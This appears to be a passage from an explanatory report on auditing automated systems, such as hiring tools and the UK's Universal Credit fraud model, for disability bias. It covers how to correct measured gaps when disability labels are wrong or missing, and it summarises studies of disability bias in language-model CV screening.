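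Medical records have a similar gap. Most US practices have no consistent, widely adopted way to record disability status or accommodation needs in electronic records, according to MCD's *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). *Beyond the Checkbox* describes a patient who requests adjustments for a screening appointment and arrives weeks later to find that staff have not prepared them. An auditor searching the clinic's records for such requests might also miss hers.

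Oregon has tried to fill the gap by asking people directly. GAO reports that the state's health authority adds three functional questions to the ACS-6, on learning, communication, and mood or behaviour (including hallucinations). The last question should identify some of the people with psychiatric disabilities whom the ACS-6 misses. Since 2024 the authority has also let people describe their disability in their own words and choose the accommodations they need from a list.

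**Free text in medical notes** can supply details that codes leave out. A doctor may write that a patient walks with a stick, or that a daughter interprets for her deaf father, without entering a code for either. A simple keyword search for such phrases would also wrongly pick up "denies difficulty walking" and "mother was blind". A language model can handle these sentences better, but it can't recover what the doctor left out. The notes from a visit about a broken wrist may not mention that the patient is autistic. The auditor also has to process a great deal of private information unrelated to disability.

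### Accommodation requests and assistive technology

A request for an adjustment is useful to an auditor looking for barriers because it shows that someone expects a system to cause them difficulty. But requests miss people who manage without help, do not know that they can ask, or fear the consequences of asking, and people whose employer has already removed the barriers. Some people also ask for adjustments because of pregnancy or religion, so the auditor needs the reason for each request, not just a count. Oregon's question avoids part of this problem by asking what people need or want, whether or not they have requested it.

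Assistive technology use can identify disabled people who are missing from official records. In *Visually impaired users on an online social network* (2014), Shaomei Wu and Lada Adamic identified about 50,000 visually impaired Facebook users through their use of the iPhone's built-in screen reader. Screen reader use is probably one of the more specific proxies, although sighted developers also use screen readers to test their work. Caption use is much less specific because many hearing people turn captions on.

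However, an audit that uses this proxy covers only a narrow range of disabilities. It misses most people with depression, chronic pain or the bowel disease in the earlier example, because they use the same software as everyone else. Websites also cannot reliably detect screen readers, and this protects blind people from sites that might treat them worse.

### The UK's audit of its benefit fraud model

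Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has published a rare official audit of how an automated system treats people who report an illness or disability. The system is used for Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. New claimants can wait up to six weeks for their first payment, so they may ask for an advance, which they repay later. DWP paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion in the year to March 2025.

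DWP trained a machine learning model on past requests for Universal Credit advances to estimate the probability that a new request is fraudulent. According to DWP's December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the model refers high-risk requests to an employee, who decides whether to pay. The employee also receives some requests chosen at random, and doesn't see the risk scores or learn which requests the model referred.

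The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was slow to release its findings. *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) examined 51 freedom of information requests about the department's fraud detection systems. DWP carried out a fairness analysis in February 2024, refused it to two people who asked, and then gave it to a third who applied that August. It was the only bias audit DWP released in response to the 51 requests, which spanned seven years. In December 2024 the minister Andrew Western declined to publish a separate equality assessment on the grounds that it could help fraudsters (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2024). Three weeks later he told Parliament that the department's analysis had "found no issues of concern" (Parallel Parliament, *Department for Work and Pensions*, 2025).

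The first analysis, from February 2024, found statistically significant disparities in referrals and outcomes for every characteristic it examined: age, disability, marital status and nationality. But Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that redactions hid whether disabled people were more or less likely to face a mistaken referral. DWP had expected some disparity because it links disability to higher Universal Credit payments. It concluded that the results raised no immediate concern about discrimination, since a person makes every decision.

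The second analysis, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), covers requests made between April 2024 and March 2025 and gives the actual ratios. It does not report a result for disability as such. DWP asks claimants optional equality questions, but uses the answers only if at least 70% of people respond with something other than "prefer not to say". The claimants referred by the model did not reach that level. This may be a sign of differential non-response, because someone making a false claim has little reason to fill in an optional questionnaire.

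DWP instead used the answer to a question on the claim form: "Do you have any disabilities, illnesses, or ongoing conditions?" It calls a "yes" a reported illness. The department warns that this includes illnesses that would not count as disabilities under the Equality Act, and that nobody should use the result as an approximation for any protected characteristic. *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a statement from the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, describes reported illness as a proxy for disability.

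The group's description fits how the question is used, since reported illness is the closest thing to disability in the published results, but it contradicts DWP's stated position in 2025. The 2024 analysis is harder to classify because it used the word "disability" and Computer Weekly does not report which question it was based on. DWP may have used the same answers in both years and described them more carefully the second time.

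The 2025 analysis compares groups using two ratios. The referral ratio is the share of one group that the model referred, divided by the same share for the comparison group. The correct-referral ratio does the same with the share of each group's referrals that ended with an employee refusing payment. DWP calls a ratio notable if it is below 0.80 or above 1.25.

| Claimants | Comparison group | Referral ratio | Correct-referral ratio | DWP's reading |
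|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |
| Claiming as a couple | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |

People who reported an illness were therefore much less likely to be referred, but their referrals were more often mistaken. DWP does not publish the underlying percentages, so suppose the model referred 10% of claimants who reported no illness, and employees refused 40% of those requests. The ratios would then mean that the model referred 3.7% of claimants who reported an illness, and that employees refused 22% of those requests. Out of every 1,000 claimants in each group, about 60 without a reported illness and 29 with one would be referred and then receive their money. These mistaken referrals would make up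 60% of referrals in the first group and 78% in the second. Even with different percentages, claimants with a reported illness would be less likely to face a mistaken referral unless employees refused more than about 79% of the referred requests from the other group.

DWP considers this a good outcome because both ratios are below 1, meaning that the model refers fewer people from a group in which it finds less fraud. This test depends on whether the ratios are above or below 1, but not on how far. Referrals of people aged 55 to 65 were about as inaccurate, with a ratio of 0.58, and DWP said results like that were partly why the model needed retraining. The difference is that the model referred older people more often than the comparison group, and people with a reported illness less often.

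A low correct-referral ratio can mean that the model refers people in one group on weaker grounds. It can also occur when the model applies the same threshold to everyone, if one group has more requests just above the threshold and fewer far above it. DWP could help distinguish between these explanations by publishing the results for requests just above the threshold.

The measure of a correct referral assumes that the employee was right. If an honest claimant cannot produce documents in time, perhaps because of an illness, the employee could refuse the request and DWP would count the referral as correct. DWP reports a median delay of one day for referred requests that employees approved.

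Critics have drawn stronger conclusions. Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee* states that an earlier version of the system discriminated against disabled people. The 2025 referral ratio points the other way, but it describes a later period and possibly a different label, so it does not refute the charge. Big Brother Watch wants DWP to stop using any tool with unexplained disparities. Amnesty International argues that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

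Amnesty's argument is the strongest of these on disability. The published figures give no reason to think that people who report an illness are referred more often than others, but they cannot establish how the model treats disabled people, because some disabled people answer "no" on the claim form. DWP also withholds details of the data the model uses, so outsiders cannot tell whether the answer about illness affects the score. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that a watchdog for EU citizens' rights examined the model and took no further action, but that inquiry concerned nationality, not disability.

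The model's benefit is modest. Trendall reports that it directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that employees then refused. As of April 2026, DWP still planned to retrain the model and publish another assessment that year. The department would learn more about disability by surveying a random sample of claimants, and keeping their answers from fraud staff, than by analysing the claim form again.

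### Inference from online behaviour

Software can also infer disability from data that people produce without meaning to disclose anything. In 2016, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues compared the Twitter accounts of blind and sighted people and reported that blind users had trouble controlling what their accounts revealed about their disability. In *AI and Accessibility* (2020), Morris warned that software could infer blindness from a person's Twitter profile and activity, and Parkinson's disease from their mouse movements.

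The Parkinson's example comes from *Detecting neurodegenerative disorders from web search signals* (White, Doraiswamy and Horvitz, 2018), which used the search logs of more than 31 million people. The researchers had no medical records, so they relied on searches in which people appeared to say they had the disease. They then trained software to recognise these users from signals such as cursor movements. When set to wrongly flag 10% of people without the disease, the software found 83% of those who had it. When set to wrongly flag only 1%, it found 42%.

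Even the stricter setting would produce a poor disability label. If 300 people in a population of 100,000 had Parkinson's disease, the software would find 126 of them and wrongly flag 997 others. Only about one in nine flagged people would have the disease. That might be acceptable as a first step towards a medical examination, but not for comparing two groups.

Language models have made inference much easier because they need no specially collected training data. Staab and colleagues showed in *Beyond Memorization* (2024) that models could infer attributes such as location, income and sex from Reddit posts, often from indirect clues. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du and colleagues, 2025) automated this inference, using several AI agents to gather and combine a pseudonymous account's posts. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues,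 2026) matched pseudonymous accounts to real people. If someone discusses their bipolar disorder under a false name, an employer might now be able to connect the posts to them.

None of this work establishes how accurately a model can infer disability in general. Accuracy would probably vary a great deal, since someone who mentions their guide dog is much easier to identify than someone who never writes about their health. Researchers tend to train and test these tools on people who have disclosed a disability somewhere. The tools may therefore work worst on people who have kept theirs private, and an auditor could not check this directly.

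### When inference is justified

People who are asked about a disability can decline to answer, but they lose that choice when an auditor infers it without telling them. If an auditor deduces from insurance claims that an employee has epilepsy, the employee loses control of a fact they may have hidden for good reason. If the inference is wrong, the employee cannot correct it because they do not know it was made.

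Inferring disability from health records also lets doctors and insurers decide who counts as disabled. The insurance study acknowledges that its use of diagnoses is consistent with the medical model of disability. Records leave out people who are still waiting for an autism diagnosis or cannot afford to see a specialist. If companies improved their systems only for the groups in such data, the people the health system already serves worst would benefit least.

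The most serious objection is that a tool for finding disabled people can also be used to exclude them. An employer that could label its 5,000 applicants for an audit could use the same labels to reject them. The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* already allege that hiring software does something similar with employment gaps and medical leave. A tool that works on public posts or mouse movements is more dangerous than one that needs hospital records, because anyone who obtains it can use it on strangers. Auditors should therefore not build new tools to infer disability from online behaviour when they are likely to get only a rough estimate of the gap between disabled and non-disabled people.

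Using existing records is easier to justify when nobody can ask the people concerned. An auditor may need to examine decisions from ten years ago, or a hospital system whose patients have since died. Some people are too ill to answer a survey. In the Ontario study, maternal death was one of the outcomes of interest, and a survey of new mothers would have missed the women who died.

In such cases the auditor should work inside the secure system that already holds the records, release only group results and then delete the inferred labels, which EU and UK law treats as health data. If at least a few hundred of the people can still be reached, the auditor should ask a random sample of them about disability and compare their answers with the records. This would give a sensitivity and specificity for the audited population, which cannot be obtained from published studies of other populations.

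## Correcting the measured gap when labels are wrong or missing

Mistakes in disability labels usually make a disparity look smaller than it is, because they put some non-disabled people in the group labelled disabled and some disabled people in the comparison group, making the two groups more alike. An auditor who knows how common these mistakes are can correct for them if they are unrelated to the decision being audited. Mistakes in disability labels often are related to the decision, and the correction can then fail badly.

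### Errors unrelated to the decision

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled disabled who really are disabled. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of everyone else who really are not. Suppose software advances disabled applicants at rate *a* and other applicants at rate *b*. If label errors are unrelated to the decision once true status is known, people with a wrong label advance at the same rate as others who share their true status. Each group's rate is then a weighted average of *a* and *b*:

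rate in the labelled group = PPV × a + (1 − PPV) × b

rate in the unlabelled group = (1 − NPV) × a + NPV × b

Subtracting the first line from the second gives:

measured gap = (b − a) × (PPV + NPV − 1)

The true gap is b − a, and the second bracket is the factor by which label errors shrink it. The factor is 1 for a perfect label and 0 for one assigned at random.

The US panel survey by Rennane and Morris, which compared self-identification with the ACS-6, provides realistic error rates. The table applies the survey's overlap between the two measures to 10,000 people, with self-identification taken as the truth and the ACS-6 as the label.

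| | "Yes" to the ACS-6 | "No" to the ACS-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify as disabled | 1,190 | 580 |
| Do not identify as disabled | 800 | 7,430 |

The PPV is 1,190 / 1,990 = 0.60 and the NPV is 7,430 / 8,010 = 0.93, so the factor is 0.53. If the software advances 20% of disabled people and 30% of the others, the true impact ratio is 0.67. In the "yes" column it advances 238 disabled people and 240 others, or 24.0% of the column. In the "no" column it advances 116 and 2,229, or 29.3%. The measured gap is therefore 5.3 points instead of 10, and the measured ratio is 0.82 instead of 0.67, so a system that fails the 0.80 threshold appears to pass.

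The factor changes little here with which set of questions is treated as the truth. It is 0.58 when the ACS-6 is the truth and self-identification is the label, and 0.54 when the WG-SS replaces the ACS-6.

The auditor recovers the true gap by dividing the measured gap by the factor, which gives 5.3 / 0.53 = 10 points. An impact ratio also requires the rate for each group. Of the 10,000 people, 17.7% are disabled and the software advanced 28.2%, so the rate for non-disabled people is 28.2 + 0.177 × 10 = 30%. The rate for disabled people is 10 points lower, at 20%.

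The division that corrects the gap also enlarges its margin of error. A margin of 2 points becomes 3.8 points after the correction, even if the auditor knows the PPV and NPV exactly. If the PPV could be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.70 and the NPV from 0.90 to 0.95, a measured gap of 5.3 points could reflect a true gap of 8 to 13 points.

Auditors should also be wary of using a PPV measured in another population, because PPV depends on how common disability is. In the panel, the ACS-6 had a sensitivity of 67% and a specificity of 90% against self-identification. If only 10% of a company's applicants were disabled and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, the PPV would fall to 0.43 and the factor to 0.40.

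When disabled people are a small minority, wrongly labelling others as disabled distorts the measured gap more than missing disabled people does. The earlier proxy, with 40% sensitivity and 95% specificity, has a factor of 0.41 when applied to 5,000 applicants of whom 500 are disabled. Doubling the sensitivity to 80% would increase the factor to 0.62, but raising the specificity to 99% would increase it to 0.75. Missing a few hundred disabled people barely changes the average of a comparison group of thousands, whereas the same number of wrongly labelled people can make up half of the group labelled disabled. A very broad question about health conditions is therefore risky as the only label.

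The same formula works for gaps in false positive rates. An auditor of the software that flags suspected cheating would need the PPV and NPV among honest applicants only.

Computer scientists have used this kind of relationship to train systems as well as audit them. In *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) consider people who conceal their group in a survey for fear of discrimination. They show that when label errors follow a particular mixing model, a developer can still train a fair system by changing how large a gap the training allows.

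### The 0.80 threshold in 2026

The four-fifths rule, the source of the 0.80 threshold, does not cover disability. The EEOC (1978) guidelines apply it to "any race, sex, or ethnic group" and predate the Americans with Disabilities Act by 12 years. Even for race and sex, the rule is only a guide. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

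The guidelines lost much of their official support in 2026. On 9 June the Justice Department announced an opinion from its Office of Legal Counsel (2026) that they are unconstitutional. The opinion concerns Title VII, the employment law on race, sex, religion and national origin. The federal personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its regulations, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to issue its final withdrawal in November, effective January 2027. Law360 has since reported that the proposal went to the White House for review.

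The withdrawal would not repeal Title VII, and National Law Review notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies could still enforce it. Researchers also still use the 0.80 threshold. The August 2026 paper *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* measures two systems against it. For disability, the threshold is a convention with no legal force. An auditor who uses it should apply it to the corrected ratio and report the range around that ratio.

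### Errors related to the decision

The correction assumes that label errors are unrelated to the decision. When they are related, a problem statisticians call differential error, the measured gap can be too small, too large or in the wrong direction.

Suppose 1,000 of 5,000 applicants are disabled, only 300 of them disclose it, and those 300 do better than the other 700, perhaps because they asked for and received adjustments, or because recruiters attach less stigma to their impairments.

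| Applicants | Number | Advanced | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disabled, disclosed | 300 | 84 | 28% |
| Disabled, did not disclose | 700 | 116 | 16.6% |
| Not disabled | 4,000 | 1,200 | 30% |

The software advanced 200 of the 1,000 disabled applicants (20%) and 30% of the 4,000 others, so the true gap is 10 points. But the auditor knows only who disclosed a disability. The selection rate is 28% for the 300 who disclosed and 1,316 / 4,700 = 28% for everyone else, so the measured gap is zero. Everyone who disclosed is disabled, so the PPV is 1, and the NPV is 4,000 / 4,700 = 0.85. The formula divides the measured gap by PPV + NPV − 1 = 0.85, which still gives zero. If the 300 had advanced at 20%, like disabled applicants as a whole, the auditor would have measured a gap of 8.5 points and corrected it to 10.

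Employment figures from Rennane and Morris suggest that this assumption often fails, and in their data the correction would overshoot. Among people who identified as disabled, 22% of those who answered "yes" to at least one ACS-6 question were in work, compared with 39% of those who answered "no" to all of them. If the errors were unrelated to employment, the two figures would be about equal. Suppose 70% of the people whom neither measure classed as disabled were in work. The true employment gap, calculated from this and the survey's figures, would then be about 41 points. An auditor using the ACS-6 would measure a gap of 30 points, divide it by 0.53 and report 58. The disabled people identified by the ACS-6 are less likely to work than those it misses, so its errors shrink the gap less than the formula assumes.

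Being in work is a different outcome from passing a hiring screen, and the size of the problem may differ between the two. But labels are better at finding people with severe, obvious impairments than people with mild or hidden ones, and employers are likely to treat these two groups differently.

A proxy creates a further problem if the software also uses it. For example, an auditor might infer disability from long gaps in a CV, while the software rejects people with such gaps. Non-disabled parents who took time off to raise children would be labelled disabled and rejected, so part of the disparity the auditor reports against disabled people would come from the rejection of these parents.

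### Missing answers

Some applicants have no label. In the earlier example of 5,000 applicants, 200 said they were disabled, 3,300 said they were not, and the other 1,500 declined to answer or left the question blank. The software advanced 204 of those 1,500.

Without assumptions about the 1,500 applicants whose disability status is unknown, the data are consistent with a large gap in either direction. If, among these 1,500, everyone the software rejected is disabled and no one it advanced is, the selection rates are 1% for disabled applicants and 27% for the others. If instead everyone it advanced is disabled and no one it rejected is, the rates are 55% and 16%.

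Neither extreme is believable, so the auditor can test a range of milder assumptions. Suppose that between 10% and 50% of the people who declined to answer are disabled, that the same range applies to those who left the question blank, and that disability is unrelated to the decision within each group. The impact ratio then lies between 0.56 and 0.67, well below 0.80. If disabled people who declined did worse than nondisabled people who declined, the true ratio would be even lower.

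### Probabilities in place of labels

An auditor who has only a proxy for disability can estimate each person's probability of being disabled. The simplest way to use these probabilities is to turn them into labels, for example by treating everyone above 50% as disabled. The auditor can instead split each person between the groups, so that someone with a 30% chance of being disabled has a weight of 0.3 in the disabled group and 0.7 in the non-disabled group.

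Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, compare the two approaches for race. In their example, a bank approves all 100 applicants from a rich neighbourhood, 70 of whom belong to the advantaged race, and rejects all 100 from a poor neighbourhood, 30 of whom belong to it. The true gap in approval rates is 70% − 30% = 40 points. Labelling everyone by the majority race of their neighbourhood gives a gap of 100 points, because everyone approved is counted as advantaged and everyone rejected as disadvantaged. Splitting each person between the two races by probability gives the correct gap of 40 points.

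Splitting works here because the bank treats neighbours of different races alike. Chen and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate is correct in large samples if group membership is unrelated to the decision among people with the same proxy information. If disadvantaged people do worse than their neighbours, the estimated gap is too small.

They then tested both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which recorded race. Labels based on location exaggerated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and the weighted method understated them. Stricter cut-offs made the exaggeration worse, and at 90% the method discarded 63% of applicants as unclassifiable. The bias was smaller at lower cut-offs because two errors happened to offset each other, so lower cut-offs are not safer.

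Later research on race found the opposite error. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) used linked voter and insurance records from North Carolina and found that inferred race labels pull estimated gaps towards zero, even when most of the labels are right. It also warns that such audits can produce false signs of unfairness. Both can happen because mixing the groups shrinks a gap, while a link between the proxy and the outcome can enlarge it. The errors in North Carolina varied with the racial make-up and wealth of each area, so an auditor could not have worked out which effect was stronger from one overall accuracy figure.

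The assumption behind the weighted method is especially hard to defend for disability. Suppose the auditor knows only the applicants' ages. Of the 5,000 applicants, 4,000 are under 50 and 1,000 are older. In the younger group 5% are disabled, and in the older group 30% are. The software advances 10% of disabled applicants and 20% of the others, whatever their age, so it advances 19.5% of the younger group and 17% of the older one.

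The weighted method estimates a selection rate of 18.0% for disabled applicants and 19.1% for the others, so the true gap of 10 points appears as 1.1 points and the true impact ratio of 0.50 appears as 0.94. The method assumes that the software treats disabled and non-disabled people of the same age alike, which is what the auditor is trying to test.

The auditor could instead assume that age affects selection only through disability. Between the two age groups, the disabled share rises by 25 percentage points and the selection rate falls by 2.5. Extrapolating from a disabled share of 0% to 100% gives a gap of 10 points, the correct answer. But if the software also rejected older people because of their age, the auditor would wrongly attribute that effect to disability. The auditor could therefore get a gap of 1 point or 10 from the same records, and cannot tell from them which assumption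 is right.

### Bounds when datasets cannot be linked

An auditor can calculate every gap consistent with the data instead of choosing an assumption. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an auditor who has two datasets and cannot match the people in them. One contains decisions and proxy information such as age. The other, perhaps a census, contains the same proxy information and group membership, but no decisions. They prove that these datasets generally cannot determine the gap, and call any single estimate "fundamentally spurious". Their method finds the narrowest range that contains every possible gap.

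In the age example, 200 of the 4,000 younger applicants are disabled. The software advanced 780 younger applicants, who could include anywhere from 0 to all 200 of the disabled ones. It also advanced 170 of the 1,000 older applicants, of whom anywhere from 0 to 170 could be disabled. In total, it advanced between 0 and 370 of the 500 disabled applicants, so their selection rate lies between 0% and 74%. Without the ages, the range would have been 0% to 100%.

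Even with an excellent proxy, the direction of the gap may be unknown. Suppose a benefit record marks 400 applicants, 360 of them disabled, and misses the other 140 disabled applicants. At the same selection rates of 10% for disabled applicants and 20% for non-disabled applicants, the software advances 44 of the marked applicants and 906 of the 4,600 others.

- Among the marked applicants, only 40 are not disabled, so at least 4 of the 44 whom the software advanced must be disabled. All 44 could be.
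- Among the others, it could have advanced anywhere from none to all of the 140 disabled people.

The software therefore advanced between 4 and 184 disabled applicants, or between 1% and 37% of them. The corresponding rate for non-disabled applicants falls from 21% to 17%, so the gap could be from 20 points against disabled people to 20 points in their favour.

The range of possible gaps narrows a great deal if we assume that the software does not favour disabled applicants over others with the same benefit status. It can then have advanced at most 67 of the 500, so the gap is at least 6 points. The weighted method would give the same figure, so an auditor who finds the assumption credible can report the weighted estimate as a lower limit on the disparity. The assumption would fail if the employer had a scheme to recruit disabled people.

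Kallus and colleagues applied their method to mortgage lending and to doses of warfarin, a blood-thinning drug, and found that better proxies and extra assumptions narrowed the ranges. They regard a wide range as a useful warning against drawing conclusions from weak data.

### Why disability strains these methods

All of these methods assume that each person has a true status, which the label may record incorrectly. For race, researchers generally treat people's own descriptions as the truth. For disability, the auditor has to choose a definition before correcting the gap, and a different definition may give a different gap. Correcting for wrong survey answers also does not account for people whose status changed between the survey and the decision.

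Bounds calculated from two datasets are valid only if people with the same proxy information are equally likely to be disabled in both. This is probably not true of a census and a dataset of job applicants, because many disabled people of working age are not looking for work. If 30% of local adults over 50 are disabled, the share among applicants over 50 may be much lower.

Error rates also differ between impairments. The ACS-6 misses a larger share of people with psychiatric disabilities than of deaf people. If an employer's video interview software treats those two groups differently, a single PPV for all disabled people won't correct the result for either group. Dividing the sample by impairment would help, but the groups soon become too small to measure the gap reliably.

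Researchers can test corrections to measured racial gaps on datasets that record race. *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities* (2026) hides each person's race in 30,162 census records, estimates the racial gaps in high income from a proxy, and compares the estimates with the gaps calculated from recorded race. The paper presents the result as a caution, not as a finding about inequality. The same test for disability would need a dataset with both decisions and careful disability labels, which few auditors have.

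### Correcting with a validation sample

To correct the measured gap, an auditor can draw a validation sample, a small random subset of people for whom the auditor obtains the best available disability label. If the auditor samples separately by decision as well as by existing label, the correction doesn't depend on label errors being unrelated to the decision.

Take the 5,000 applicants with selective disclosure, where the measured gap was zero. Among the 4,700 who did not disclose, the software advanced 1,316 and rejected 3,384. The auditor interviews 200 people from each of these groups and finds that 18 of the advanced applicants (9%) and 35 of the rejected ones (17.5%) are disabled. Scaling up gives the following estimates:

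| Applicants | Number | Estimated disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed, advanced | 84 | 84 |
| Disclosed, rejected | 216 | 216 |
| Did not disclose, advanced | 1,316 | 118 |
| Did not disclose, rejected | 3,384 | 592 |

The software therefore advanced about 202 of 1,010 disabled applicants (20%) and 1,198 of 3,990 others (30%), which recovers the hidden 10-point gap. With only 400 interviews, the margin of error is about 7 points, so the gap is probably between 3 and 17 points. Four times as many interviews would at least halve the margin.

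This approach needs only the share of disabled people in each group, and the auditor never has to guess the status of anyone outside the sample. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) develops a related idea for machine learning called quantification, in which software estimates how common a characteristic is in a group without having to classify each member correctly.

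The full procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the definition of disability and the best affordable way to measure it, such as an interview that covers functional difficulties, fluctuating conditions and identity.
2. Divide people by label and by decision, and draw a random sample from each combination. Include people who gave no answer.
3. Use interviewers who do not work for the employer and do not know the decisions. In the United States, check first that the law permits the questions.
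4. Estimate the disabled share in each combination, scale up, and calculate the selection rates, the gap and the impact ratio.
5. Calculate the gap again with the PPV and NPV formula. A large difference between the two results is a sign of differential error.
6. Change the assumptions, including the definition of disability and the behaviour of people who refused an interview, and publish the range of results beside the uncorrected figures.

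Missing labels also affect what an auditor recommends. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) studies audits that choose between ways of making a system fairer. It compares the recommendations made with incomplete and complete labels, and repeats the complete-label audit with different random settings. If the recommendation changes about as often between those repeats as it does between incomplete and complete labels, the missing labels may not be the cause. An auditor comparing fixes for a hiring system could run the same check and publish the result.

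The interviews may also be wrong, because people who hid a disability from an employer may hide it from an interviewer too. If a quarter of the disabled people in each group of interviewees said they were not disabled, the true gap in the example would be 11.5 points instead of 10. Errors related to the decision to advance or reject an applicant would change the gap more. Suppose a fifth of the rejected applicants who reported a disability do not meet the auditor's definition and would not have reported one if they had been advanced. The gap would then be 6.5 points. The auditor should publish both figures, along with the 7-point margin of error from the small sample.

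## Testing a system without labels for the people it judges

An auditor can learn a lot about a hiring system without knowing which real applicants are disabled. In a matched-pair test, the auditor gives the system two inputs that differ only in a sign of disability and compares the outputs. For speech and video software, the auditor can use recordings from volunteers who have said whether they are disabled. In a barrier review, experts and disabled testers determine what a tool requires applicants to do. These methods don't require a disability field in the employer's records, but they don't measure the selection rate for disabled applicants.

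### Building a matched pair

Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, believed they were the first to measure disability bias in CV screening by a popular generative AI tool. They tested GPT-4, then a leading language model, as follows:

1. They took the CV of one of the researchers, a disabled graduate student in computer science. She had already passed a recruiter's first screening for the job they used, a student research post at a large software company.
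2. They wrote a version with four items that each named a disability: a leadership award (as a finalist), a $2,000 scholarship, a seat on a student panel and membership of a student association. These items made up less than 7% of the CV.
3. They left all four items out of the comparison CV.
4. They repeated step 2 for five specific disabilities and for the general word "disability".
5. They gave GPT-4 the job description and both CVs, and asked it to rank the candidates and list their pros and cons. They did this ten times for each disability.
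6. As a check, they also asked GPT-4 ten times to rank two identical copies of the comparison CV.

The CV with the extra items contained everything in the other CV plus more achievements, so an unbiased system should have ranked it first every time. GPT-4 did so in 15 of 60 trials. The last column gives the results for a customised GPT-4 that the researchers had told to avoid ableist bias and follow principles of disability justice.

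| Disability named in the CV | Ranked first by GPT-4 (of 10) | Ranked first by the customised version (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| "Disability" | 5 | 10 |
| Blindness | 5 | 8 |
| Depression | 2 | 2 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 | 5 |
| Deafness | 1 | 9 |
| Autism | 0 | 3 |
| Total (of 60) | 15 | 37 |

Ten trials are enough to detect only a very strong preference. If GPT-4 had chosen at random, the chance of it never ranking the autism CV first in ten trials would have been about 1 in 1,000, but the chance of it doing so twice or fewer would have been about 1 in 18. GPT-4 ranked the blindness CV first in five of ten trials, but this does not show that it treated blind candidates fairly, because the true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. All the trials used one person's CV and one job.

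GPT-4's explanations help show what went wrong. It mentioned diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) 290 times when discussing the CVs with disability items and 113 times for the others, although only one of the four extra items was about DEI. It also tended to describe the disabled candidate's research as narrower. In one explanation, it criticised a focus on "AI for cerebral palsy", although the researchers had mentioned the condition only in the four extra items (the award, scholarship, panel and association).

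These explanations also suggest an objection to the design. One CV includes a student panel and an association that the other lacks, so GPT-4 may have been reacting partly to campaigning or diversity work, not only to disability. Glazko and colleagues left these items out of the comparison CV instead of rewording them because a real applicant who renamed an award would be misrepresenting it, and the new name might sound more prestigious. They also found that GPT-4 did not penalise extra awards unrelated to disability, which weakens the objection. An auditor could test it further by giving the comparison CV a panel and an association for some other group, such as first-generation students.

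In the check with identical CVs, GPT-4 declared a tie in seven of the ten trials and picked a winner in the other three, sometimes while stating that the CVs were the same. An auditor who skips this check may mistake ordinary inconsistency for bias.

### Larger tests of hiring decisions

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested 29 language models on 177 US occupations. They generated 100 candidates for each occupation and made eight versions of each candidate's CV, covering every combination of male or female, Black or white, and disabled or not. A short block near the top stated these characteristics. Each model then chose between candidates in 70,800 pairs, presented in random order.

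The two candidates in a pair also had different qualifications, so the researchers used regression to isolate the effect of disability:

log(odds of choosing A over B) = β × (A disabled − B disabled) + effects of sex, race, qualifications and order

Here "A disabled" is 1 if candidate A reports a disability and 0 if not. For the 20 models trained to follow instructions, β was −0.066. The odds of choosing a disabled candidate over an otherwise identical one were therefore e^−0.066 = 0.94, or about 48 choices in 100 instead of 50. The same models favoured women by 13% and Black candidates by 8%.

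Some models penalised disabled candidates and others favoured them, so an employer needs the result for the model it uses, not just the average penalty of 6%. The CVs also stated that the candidate had a disability without naming it. If models respond to autism and blindness as differently as GPT-4 did in 2024, a test that doesn't name the disability could miss a severe penalty for one group. The study tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI and Google have since released newer models.

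Wang and colleagues compare the 6% with a review of experiments on human employers, who gave disabled applicants 41% fewer positive responses. But the employers decided whether to reply to an application, while each model had to choose one of two candidates. In some of those experiments, the applications also disclosed a specific condition, such as the spinal cord injury in the one Trewin describes.

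The study also traces part of the penalty to alignment, the later stage of training that adapts a model to human preferences. In ten comparisons of the same model before and after alignment, the disability penalty grew by 152%. The published coefficients imply a rise from about 3% to about 8%. In one model family's public training data, the researchers found that safety examples mentioned disability slightly less often than gender or race, and included arguments for disabled people's equal standing much less often. This fits their explanation, but it doesn't prove that the shortage of such examples caused the penalty.

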